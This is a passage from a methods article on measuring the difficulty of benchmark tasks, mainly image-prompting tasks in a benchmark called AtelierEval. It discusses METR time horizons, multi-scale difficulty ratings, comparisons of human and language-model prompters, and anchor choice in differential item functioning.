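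A benchmark builder who measures difficulty by attempts should run blind rewriting on every task, with the same number of attempts. If people do little better than the blind rewriter, the task mostly rewards trying again, whereas a large gap suggests that they are probably learning something from the pictures.

The number of attempts that a target takes also depends partly on the interface. When Vafa and colleagues let people choose between suggested variations of a picture instead of rewriting the prompt, the average improvement more than doubled.

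### Human completion time as a difficulty scale

The time a person needs is another measure of effort, and the best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers mostly tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do them and usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times. It then fits a curve for each AI model:

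$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the AI model completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which $p$ is one half, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. With $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$, the horizon is 128 minutes, and the model has a 27 percent chance on a task twice as long.

The main attraction of measuring difficulty in hours is that people can understand the unit without knowing what a logit is. The scale can also compare models that no ordinary test could. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

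The scale gets unreliable near its upper end because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that paying one person to do a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

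METR published its latest version in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When the models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Open-ended prompting tasks such as the hotel print raise a similar problem, because success is a matter of opinion and it isn't clear when to stop timing.

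### What critics say about human time

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 AI models and compared it with the time humans take to complete the tasks. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, but hardly predicted it for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours. They also cite two earlier studies, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of paid work, in which human time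 predicted difficulty poorly.

Writing a prompt usually takes minutes. In ArtWhisperer, the median time per prompt was 18 seconds, so nine prompts took roughly three minutes. Most prompting tasks would therefore fall in the range where human time was least informative, although that pattern may be specific to METR's software tasks.

The human times are also uncertain. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's value. For the rest, it takes the geometric mean of only the successful attempts. If two engineers finish a task in one hour and four hours, its length is two hours, even if two others gave up after a whole day. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, though the estimated pace of progress changed by less than 10 percent in every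 variation of the analysis. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* points out that METR has acknowledged that its human testers had fairly weak incentives, and better-motivated people might have been much faster.

### Why time means little for a language model

METR uses human time even when it tests AI models. It doesn't report how long the models take because that varies greatly with the provider and the setup. On faster hardware, the same language model writes the same prompt in less time, although the task is no easier. The model can also write 20 prompts at once in about the time it needs for one.

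A builder could count the words that a model generates before it submits its prompt, which removes the effect of the hardware. But some models write more than others, and many have a setting for how much they reason. A model can also generate few words and still misunderstand the brief. For example, the hotel brief would seem easy for a model that quickly wrote a prompt for a hotel lobby.

### Benchmarks that allow only one attempt

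*AtelierEval* accepts one prompt per task, so its results correspond to only the first of the invented chain's three rows. That row isn't enough to calculate the stopping time, or even to tell which of two targets takes longer.

Suppose the chain above describes target A. For target B, 40 percent of first prompts score in the low band, 40 percent in the middle band and 20 percent in the top band. Players in the low band move as they do for A. Of those in the middle band, only 10 percent reach the top with the next prompt, while 70 percent stay in the middle and 20 percent fall back to the low band. The table shows the share of players who have reached the top band after a given number of prompts.

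| Prompts allowed | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 34% | 28% |
| 5 | 58% | 37% |
| Expected stopping time | 6 prompts | 14 prompts |

Target B is easier with one or two prompts and harder with three or more. A real target might be like B if its general look is easy to describe but one detail is hard to put into words.

*AtelierEval* makes four pictures from each prompt, and the prompter changes nothing between them. The number of pictures it takes to get a correct one therefore depends on how consistently the image model carries out the prompt, so the four pictures can't replace revisions by the prompter.

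Completion time doesn't work as a measure of difficulty for *AtelierEval* either. METR can stop timing when a program confirms success, but *AtelierEval*'s prompters stop when they are satisfied with their wording, before they have seen a picture. A prompter may finish the hotel brief quickly but fail because they overlooked its ban on people, or take a long time copying every requirement of the comic strip and do well. Averaging only the successful times would leave at most two novices and two skilled users per task, and often none.

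A benchmark builder who cares about both kinds of difficulty could let prompters revise up to ten times in a separate trial and publish the share who have succeeded after each prompt, as in the table. The first figure is the success rate for a single attempt, and the later ones show how much people gain by trying again. Adding the same figures for blind rewriting would show how much of that gain requires no knowledge of the target.

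## Rating difficulty by judgement

Failure rates and stopping times take a lot of work to collect because many people have to attempt every task. Reading a task and judging how hard it looks takes much less work, and a language model can do this for thousands of tasks in a day. Such ratings can sort tasks into rough groups before a trial, but they rank individual tasks poorly. Language models also tend to rate exam questions as easier than students find them.

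### Eighteen scales instead of one

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed the most thorough rating system so far, described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their 2026 *Nature* paper of the same title presents the final version. They rate each task on 18 separate demands, each from 0 (none) to 5 or more, rather than rating its overall difficulty.

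| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences, everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality, volume |

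Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have already appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests, since a model may have memorised a familiar question. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs for the task. Ten simple additions marked as one question are harder than a single addition because errors accumulate, but they require no more skill at arithmetic. The volume scale therefore covers much of what challenge load measures and separates it from the other demands. A separate percentage records how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

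Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example tasks for each. One example is a well-known puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

### How a language model assigns the levels

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample. The researchers measured agreement with an index that compares the variance of the ratings, $s^2$, with the variance expected if raters picked levels at random:

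$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{random}}}$$

Ratings chosen at random from six equally likely levels would have a variance of about 2.9. The five people's index averaged 0.83, so their ratings of a question typically had a standard deviation of about 0.7 levels.

The five then reached a consensus through the Delphi method, in which raters revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues report 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so the method doesn't depend on a particular annotator.

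These agreement figures are somewhat inflated, because real ratings aren't spread evenly over the six levels. On the scale for modelling other minds, both the people and GPT-4o rated about half of the sample at level 0, and it is easy to agree that a chemistry question has nothing to do with other people's beliefs.

### From demands to predictions

The researchers ran 15 language models on all the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale. A model's ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. This number comes from that model's results alone, so it doesn't change when other models are added to the study, whereas estimates from item response theory do.

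The profiles can explain results that look odd. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scored 61.8 percent on the easier part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and slightly less, 59.1 percent, on the science questions of GPQA, even though GPQA demands less reasoning. But GPQA also demands a lot of scientific knowledge, which the mathematics problems don't.

To predict success on single questions, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each model's results. The only inputs were the 18 levels and the guessing percentage. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5 on average.

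For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained the same kind of predictor on that rating alone. The table gives averages over the 15 models.

| Information given to the predictor | Questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 scales and guessing percentage | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

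On familiar tasks, a language model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions did as well as the scales, at 0.84, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks.

On entirely new benchmarks, however, the 18 scales scored only 0.05 higher than the single rating. The advantage may disappear for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1. With levels assigned by DeepSeek-V3, the scales scored 0.67 for o1 on new benchmarks, about the same as GPT-4o's single rating.

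Zhou and colleagues give two likely reasons for the decline. The 20 benchmarks don't cover enough combinations of demands, and very few of their questions are hard enough for the best models. The second problem must be worse now, since all 15 models are far behind current ones.

### Does this answer the call for an objective metric?

It is the best answer so far, but it replaces the single number that *AtelierEval* found missing with a profile of 18.

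Anyone can rate a task on the scales before a prompter has tried it. The levels mostly keep their meaning as models change, because a level 4 demand for logic is still level 4 even when every model can meet it. Atypicality is an exception, since a published task becomes more familiar every year.

The scales can't rank all tasks in one order of difficulty, because the right weights differ between models, as they do for challenge primitives. Logical reasoning was the second most useful feature for predicting the success of Llama models but wasn't in the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models.

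The levels also rest on human judgement. Zhou and colleagues say there is no ground truth for them, so the ratings are objective only in the sense that other people can apply the same written rules and get similar levels.

### What prompting would need in addition

The first version of the scales covers text only, but several apply directly to prompting. One covers identifying relevant information, which a prompter must do to leave the hotel out of the hotel print. Another covers modelling other minds, which is close to working out what the client wants.

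Prompting also needs scales for reading a target picture and for putting its appearance into words. A rubric for the latter could run as follows:

- Level 0: the brief already contains all the necessary wording.
- Level 1: the prompter has to name common objects and colours.
- Level 3: the prompter has to know the established name of a style, a kind of lighting or a composition.
- Level 5: the effect has no common name, and the prompter has to build it from several descriptions.

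The image model needs its own scales because it has to carry out the prompt. The table uses invented levels to show how someone might rate three of the tasks from earlier sections.

| Scale | Hotel print | Comic strip | Cloud picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompter: working out unstated wishes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompter: choosing relevant details | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Prompter: putting appearance into words | 3 | 1 | 4 |
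| Prompter: volume | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image model: exact lettering | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Image model: consistency between panels | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If a builder replaces SDXL with a better image model, the ratings in the last two rows stay the same and only the image model's abilities change. This would account for the large differences between image models better than giving each one a single handicap. No one will know whether such scales predict anything until prompters have attempted the tasks.

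### Human labels against models' results

Many datasets come with human difficulty labels, so researchers can compare the labels with difficulty estimated from models' results.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six science, mathematics and reasoning datasets. They fitted a Rasch model to existing leaderboard results from between 4,354 and 5,870 language models per dataset, then compared the estimates with school grade, number of reasoning steps, and question and answer length. For ARC, a set of school science questions, they also compared the estimates with experts' ratings from 1 to 3 and two classifications of the thinking required.

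Most of the rank correlations were weak. On ARC, all were positive but small, including the one for the experts' ratings. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions, most were around zero or negative. The highest were 0.56 for answer length in the mathematics dataset MATH and 0.49 for reasoning steps in GSM8K, but neither measure was consistent across datasets. The correlation for reasoning steps was −0.08 in MATH, and the one for answer length was −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, where longer answers went with easier questions.

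Noise in the model-based estimates is an unlikely explanation, because newer models that weren't used to produce the estimates did steadily worse as estimated difficulty rose. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. But their evidence is weaker for direct human judgement than for the other measures, because text length is a crude stand-in for judgement and only ARC had expert ratings of difficulty.

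Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, found better agreement. They estimated the difficulty of 500 MATH problems from the results of 140 models released between July 2023 and September 2025, and compared the estimates with the dataset's own five levels, which the other study didn't test. Median difficulty generally rose from level to level, both overall and within subjects, with exceptions at level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. The estimates also varied more at higher levels, so a "hard" label was less informative than an "easy" one.

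The two findings are compatible, because median difficulty can rise at every level even when the labels predict the difficulty of single problems poorly. Suppose human judgements of difficulty have a correlation of 0.4 with true difficulty, both follow a bell curve, and the judgements are divided into five equally large levels. Average difficulty then rises at every level, but a random problem from level 5 is harder than one from level 4 only about 60 percent of the time. A builder could use such labels to balance difficulty between two halves of a benchmark, but they are too weak to support a claim that one brief is harder than another.

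### Predicting what students find hard

A language model that rates tasks for human prompters has to predict how hard the tasks are for people, not for itself. Exams offer the best evidence on how well models do this, because results from large numbers of students give reliable measures of difficulty.

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten language models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, on a scale of 1 to 10. They converted the exam's official difficulties to the same scale and tried up to eight prompts per model. The rank correlation between each model's ratings and the official difficulties, using the model's best prompt, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers chose the best prompts on the same questions.

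All ten models rated the questions too easy on average, o3 by about three points. Giving every question the average difficulty would have led to a typical error of 1.19 points, lower than any model's, but it can't rank the questions. Adding a constant to all of o3's ratings cut its typical error from 3.5 to 1.8 points but did not change their order.

The ratings also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o's ratings of a typical question had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across the eight prompts. Most models did worse at rating questions with diagrams, tables or photographs, which they received as written descriptions. Models that see the pictures might do better, and a builder who wants ratings for imitation tasks should show them the target.

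The researchers also named a country in the instructions, such as Finland or the Philippines, to see whether four of the models would adjust their ratings for different students. The ratings moved by only about 0.35 points between countries, and the changes didn't consistently match real differences in performance. This suggests that changing a word in the prompt may not be enough to get separate ratings for novices and skilled users. Brant and colleagues recommend using language models to screen questions before human review and a small pilot.

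Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found that newer models can be worse at judging difficulty. They used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, in three levels of difficulty, and kept 217 for the main comparison. GPT-4.1 with its best settings put 62 percent of the questions in the right level. GPT-5 at its default setting labelled none of the hard questions as hard and 57 percent of them as easy. GPT-5.4 recognised only 5 percent of the hard ones. Wang and colleagues suggest a curse of knowledge, in which a model that answers every question easily can't predict where students will struggle.

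GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, close to GPT-4.1's 0.50 at default settings, but they clustered at the bottom of the scale. As with o3 on the Brazilian exam, much of the error was in the overall level of the ratings. Telling GPT-5 to respond as a weak student raised its agreement with the true levels from 0.14 to 0.43, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The same instruction slightly lowered GPT-4o's agreement.

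ConvBERT, a small language model of an older type, scored highest on that measure, at 0.63, after training on about 1,000 labelled questions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.58 without any examples, and with 217 questions the difference could easily be due to chance. Most prompting benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 tasks with known difficulties, so their builders will have to rely on general-purpose models and on people.

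### A rating procedure for prompting tasks

Raters should predict a result that a trial can check, such as how many of 20 novices using SDXL would meet less than 80 percent of the checklist. A 1-to-5 difficulty rating doesn't specify the prompter, the image model or the pass mark. Raters should make separate predictions for novices, skilled users and a named set of language models, because difficulty can differ between groups. In *AtelierEval*, skilled people did better on constrained tasks than on imitation tasks, while the reverse was true of language models.

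Five raters is a reasonable number. They shouldn't have written the tasks, and at least some of them should have taught beginners or watched them work. Each rater works alone and sees the brief and the checklist but no scores. A few example tasks with known failure rates help the raters use the scale the same way. Language models can serve as extra raters, but the builder should report their ratings separately and use models from several developers, because repeated runs of one model share the same bias.

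To measure agreement, the builder can group the predictions into three levels, such as 0–6, 7–13 and 14–20 failures, and calculate quadratic weighted kappa for each pair of raters. This is the measure that Wang and colleagues used. It extends Cohen's kappa by penalising large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

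$O_{ij}$ is the number of tasks that one rater puts in level $i$ and the other in level $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, and $K$ is the number of levels. With three levels, a one-level disagreement has a weight of 0.25 and a two-level disagreement has a weight of 1.

Suppose two raters judge 60 tasks and each puts 20 in each of three levels. They agree on 38 tasks, differ by one level on 20 and by two levels on 2. The weighted disagreement is $20 \times 0.25 + 2 = 7$. The weighted disagreement expected by chance is 20, so weighted kappa is $1 - 7/20 = 0.65$.

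Averaging several raters makes the ratings more reliable. If the predictions of any two raters have a correlation of $r$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.4$ and five raters, the reliability of the average rating is 0.77. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between raters. Five experts who have all forgotten what beginners don't know will agree with each other and still be wrong, so high agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

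The raters should discuss the tasks they disagree on most, because the brief may be ambiguous. The builder should keep the original ratings, since agreement after a discussion partly reflects who argued best.

Finally, the builder runs a trial in which every participant attempts the same set of at least 30 tasks, drawn from across the range of predicted difficulty. The builder then calculates the rank correlation between predicted and actual failure rates separately for each group. With 30 tasks, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7, which is narrow enough to identify worthless ratings but too wide to compare two good rating methods. With 100 tasks, the interval is about 0.3 to 0.6.

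The builder should also check whether the ratings order the tasks better than a simple count of challenges. If they don't, the builder can use the count, which takes less work. If the ratings order the tasks well but the predicted failure rates are too low, the builder can estimate a correction from half of the trial tasks and test it on the other half.

Ratings are most useful for human prompters, whose attempts are expensive. A language model can quickly attempt all 360 tasks of a benchmark like *AtelierEval*, so running the tasks makes more sense than guessing how hard they are.

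## Comparing humans with models when difficulty is unknown

A benchmark can show whether people or language models did better on its tasks. To show which is better at prompting in general, it would also need some tasks that are equally hard for both. In *AtelierEval*, skilled people met far more checklist items than any language model, and they stay ahead under most changes to the mix of tasks. The comparison between novices and language models is less stable. With one of the four image models, swapping 46 of the 360 tasks for tasks of another category is enough to change the winner.

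### How the human study worked

The researchers recruited the 48 participants through personal contacts, social media and university forums. The novices had limited experience with image generators. The skilled users had used them regularly over a long period and had to submit examples of their work.

A balanced Latin square, a type of rotation scheme, determined who did which task, so that no task always went to the same people or always came at the same point in a session. Each participant did six rounds of five tasks, with short breaks between rounds.

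Participants had to spend at least a minute on each task and record their screens. They could use DeepL to translate text but not to rewrite it.

The consent form estimated that novices, who received $12, would take 45 to 60 minutes and that skilled users, who received $50, would take an hour and a half to three hours. That is up to two minutes per task for novices and three to six for skilled users. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from effort rather than skill.

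Giving the language models detailed "skilled" instructions instead of plain ones made little difference. GPT-5.2's pictures met 65.7 percent of the checklist items under the plain instructions and 65.4 percent under the detailed ones. Among people, skilled prompters scored almost 20 points higher than novices.

### Do the best models match skilled users?

According to *AtelierEval*, the strongest models "perform on par with skilled users", and even the weakest "significantly outperform novice users". The table gives averages over all three categories and, for pictures, all four image models. The top three models received the detailed instructions and the bottom two the plain ones.

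| Prompter | Prompt checklist | Prompt quality | Picture checklist | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 80.6% | 3.88 | 76.7% | 3.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.7% | 4.10 | 65.4% | 3.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.5% | 4.01 | 65.4% | 4.00 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 60.1% | 3.77 | 65.1% | 3.92 |
| Novices | 56.5% | 2.90 | 56.9% | 3.01 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 47.8% | 3.27 | 60.8% | 3.89 |
| Qwen-3-VL-8B | 50.6% | 3.15 | 57.8% | 3.90 |

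The first claim is right about quality but not about the checklists. On those, skilled people lead the best models by about 11 points on pictures and 15 on prompts. A picture can look good and still ignore the brief. For example, the café banner came out in full colour instead of red and cream, but it still got 4 out of 5 for composition and 4 out of 5 for colour and lighting.

The near-tie in picture quality, which excludes imitation tasks, also combines two differences that cancel out. Skilled people's pictures scored lower than GPT-5.2's on open-ended tasks (4.14 against 4.32) but higher on constrained tasks (3.80 against 3.60).

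The second claim has the same problem. The two weakest models produced much better-looking pictures than novices did, but Qwen-3-VL-8B's lead on the picture checklist is only 0.9 points. Novices' prompts included more of the required items than either model's did. With GPT-Image-1, novices also scored slightly higher than both models on the picture checklist. *AtelierEval* doesn't report a significance test for these comparisons.

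*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) also found that the answer depends on the task and on which people the model is compared with. In the experiment, 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople with similar education wrote prompts for an image generator. In the first task they had to copy a reference picture, and in the second they had to make a picture as different from it as possible. Software measured the distance between the pictures. The artists did better than the laypeople at both tasks. GPT-4o, now long out of date, was on par with the artists in copying and slightly better on average in the second task, but it never beat the best people.

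*AtelierEval* publishes only group averages, so readers can't check whether its best individuals also stayed ahead of the models.

### Changing the mix of tasks

An overall score depends on how many tasks of each category the benchmark contains. If $w_c$ is the share of tasks in category $c$, and $g_c$ is the people's score minus the model's score in that category, then

$$\text{overall gap} = \sum_c w_c\, g_c$$

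*AtelierEval* has 120 tasks per category, so every $w_c$ is one third. Equal weights are reasonable, but real users may need a different mix. For example, a studio that makes infographics from detailed specifications would mostly have constrained tasks.

The next table compares novices with GPT-5.2 under the plain instructions, using GPT-Image-1. The last two columns give the overall score for two task mixes, each labelled with its numbers of open-ended, constrained and imitation tasks, in that order.

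| Prompter | Open-ended | Constrained | Imitation | 120, 120, 120 | 120, 166, 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 92.6 | 62.8 | 43.8 | 66.4 | 68.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.9 | 47.2 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 68.78 |

GPT-5.2 leads the novices by 5.5 points when there are equal numbers of imitation and constrained tasks. Replacing 46 imitation tasks with constrained ones puts the novices barely ahead, and each further replacement adds about 0.12 points to their lead. The prompters' scores within each category stay the same when the mix changes.

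The same calculation for skilled people and GPT-5.2 under the detailed instructions gives a result that depends much less on the mix of tasks. With GPT-Image-1, skilled people lead by 3.1 points on open-ended tasks and 33.4 on constrained tasks but trail by 6.1 on imitation tasks, for an overall lead of 10.1. With the number of open-ended tasks kept at 120, GPT-5.2 moves ahead only if the builder replaces at least 93 of the 120 constrained tasks with imitation tasks, leaving at most 27 constrained tasks and at least 213 imitation tasks.

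The next table gives the tipping points for all four image models. The benchmark always has 120 open-ended tasks, and the other 240 are constrained or imitation tasks.

| Image model | Novices lead GPT-5.2 with | GPT-5.2 leads skilled people with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 238 or more constrained tasks | 22 or fewer constrained tasks |
| GPT-Image-1 | 166 or more | 27 or fewer |
| Flux.1 Pro | 207 or more | 17 or fewer |
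| SDXL | no possible number | no possible number |

So the result for novices is fragile only with GPT-Image-1. Novices did unusually well with that model, especially on open-ended tasks. On those tasks, they scored between 63.7 and 81.9 with the other three models. GPT-Image-1 rewrites prompts, which probably fixed some of the novices' weaker ones.

Skilled people's lead is hard to reverse, but almost all of it comes from one category, the constrained tasks. Without those tasks, skilled people and GPT-5.2 both score 77.2 averaged over the four image models, so "on par" would be a fair summary. Whether people are better prompters than GPT-5.2 depends mostly on how much weight constrained tasks deserve, and on whether the models' strangely low scores on them are a good measure of what the models can do.

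### Telling ability from difficulty

Constrained and imitation tasks have nearly equal challenge loads, but models score lower on constrained tasks than on imitation tasks, and people do the reverse. The scores could fit either constrained tasks being unusually hard for language models or imitation tasks being unusually hard for people, who have to put a picture into words.

Either would be differential item functioning, in which a task is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that a difference in scores isn't enough to show this, because one group may be more able. A task with differential functioning may still be fair if it tests something that belongs in the benchmark and that one group is worse at.

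The Rasch model shows why the two are so hard to separate. Let $\delta_t$ be the extra difficulty that task $t$ has for language models, so that it is zero for people. A language model with ability $\theta$ then succeeds with probability

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - b_t - \delta_t)$$

where $b_t$ is the task's difficulty for people. Now add the same number $c$ to the ability of every language model and to the extra difficulty of every task:

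$$(\theta + c) - b_t - (\delta_t + c) = \theta - b_t - \delta_t$$

If language models do worse than people on every task, they may be one logit less able, or every task may be one logit harder for them. Adding more prompters or more tasks of the same sort can't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same results.

The usual solution is an anchor task, which the builder knows or assumes to be equally hard for people and models of equal ability. For that task $\delta_t$ is zero, which fixes $c$. The difference between the groups on the anchor then measures the gap in ability, and any difference on another task beyond that gap counts as differential functioning.

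The choice of anchor can determine whether people or models are rated as more able. The table is a rough illustration, made by converting the average scores of skilled people and of GPT-5.2 with GPT-Image-1 to logits and using each category in turn as the anchor. A negative number means the category is easier for GPT-5.2 than for an equally able person.

| Anchor category | Gap in ability | Extra difficulty for GPT-5.2: open-ended | Constrained | Imitation |
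|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | People ahead by 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| Constrained | People ahead by 1.6 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.9 |
| Imitation | GPT-5.2 ahead by 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0 |

All three rows fit the same scores equally well. In the first two, people are better prompters and GPT-5.2 is unusually good at imitation. In the third, GPT-5.2 is the slightly better prompter, and the other two categories put it at a disadvantage.

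Relative to imitation tasks, constrained tasks are 1.9 logits harder for GPT-5.2 than for skilled people. This difference is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the anchor. Wallin and Huang show that such comparisons between pairs of tasks need no anchor. The comparisons can show that two tasks affect the groups differently, but not which task is responsible.

A benchmark builder who only wants to know who does better at a certain kind of work doesn't need anchors. If the tasks are a fair sample of what a design studio orders, whoever scores higher on average would serve that studio better, whatever the reason. Anchors are necessary for claims about prompting ability in general.

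### Choosing the anchors

A wrong anchor gives wrong results without warning. In an example from Wallin and Huang, the first three of five tasks are equally hard for both groups, while the fourth and fifth are 0.6 and 0.8 logits easier for the second group. An analyst who picks the fifth as the anchor will overestimate the second group's ability by 0.8 logits. The first three tasks will then appear 0.8 logits harder for that group than they are.

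This also happens with real exams. In *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), two groups of students took versions of a 13-question exam in back-to-back sessions. With the first question as the anchor, almost all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. An automatic rule that selects the anchor to concentrate the differences in as few questions as possible chose question 12 instead.

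A simpler automatic rule sets $c$ to the median difference, which minimizes the sum of the absolute differences left after subtracting $c$. In the five-task example the differences are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the rule correctly gives zero. It works here because most of the tasks are sound. If three of the five had favoured the second group, the rule would have counted some of that advantage as ability.

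Other procedures build a set of anchors step by step, but *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out that their results may depend on which tasks they start from.

Most prompting tasks are probably not equally hard for people and language models of the same ability. Even changing the language of a question can greatly change how hard it is for models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared other languages with English and found significant differential functioning in an average of 48.3 percent of the questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8 percent of those in MMLU. In Swahili, the figure for MMLU was 69 percent. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. These estimates also depend on a choice of anchors, but they give little reason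 to expect many anchors between groups as different as people and models.

For a prompting benchmark, the most plausible anchors are probably short briefs that leave little to interpret and have few requirements to forget, such as a red clock on a white table with a one-word caption. They must be hard enough that some prompters fail, or they provide no information about ability. The builder should choose two or three different sets of anchors before looking at the results and report the ability gap under each. If people have higher estimated ability than models under every set, the claim that they are better prompters is fairly safe. If the sign of the gap depends on the set, as in the table above, the benchmark can't support a general claim about which group prompts better.

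Testing individual tasks for differential functioning takes far more than two human attempts per task. Language models that imitate people can't yet substitute for the missing human attempts. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a case in which simulated test-takers produced difficulty estimates with a typical error of 1.90, when the real difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2.

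### Language models against school pupils

Large school tests allow a more careful comparison because their designers have already tried them on representative samples of people. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025) used 88 mathematics questions for eighth-graders from TIMSS 2011, an international study. TIMSS 2011 covered 56 countries and regions, typically with a random sample of about 4,000 pupils in each.

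Four long-outdated models that could read pictures each answered the same questions under 11 slightly different versions of the instructions. The researchers then scored pupils and models both by percentage of correct answers and by item response theory.

By percentage correct, GPT-4V scored significantly higher than South Korea, the best of the 56 populations ($p < 0.01$), which looks like superhuman performance. With item response theory, GPT-4V still came first, but its lead over South Korea was no longer significant ($p = 0.24$). The method also affected the ranking of the human populations. Hungary, for example, fell from 11th to 16th place.

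Fang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V shared first place with South Korea, Singapore and Chinese Taipei. That is a little too strong, because a difference that isn't significant may still be real. The comparison is also with each population's average, so even if the model clearly beat the South Korean average, many South Korean pupils would still score higher than the model.

The study still has the anchor problem. It takes the difficulty of each question from the pupils' results and applies it to the models, so all 88 questions serve as anchors. If reading a diagram is much harder for GPT-4V than for an equally capable pupil, the method will count that as lower ability. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a test validated only on people is valid for language models, and call for tests validated on both.

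Their human sample is still much better than those of most benchmarks. It supports conclusions about eighth-graders in South Korea, whereas *AtelierEval* can only compare models with two groups of 24 volunteers, mostly young adults in North America or East Asia.

### Two models can disagree too

The comparison so far treats language models as one group, but a task that is easy for one leading model may be hard for another. The best recent evidence is from programming, where *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models on 100 tasks written by experienced engineers, with five runs per task and partial credit for incomplete solutions.

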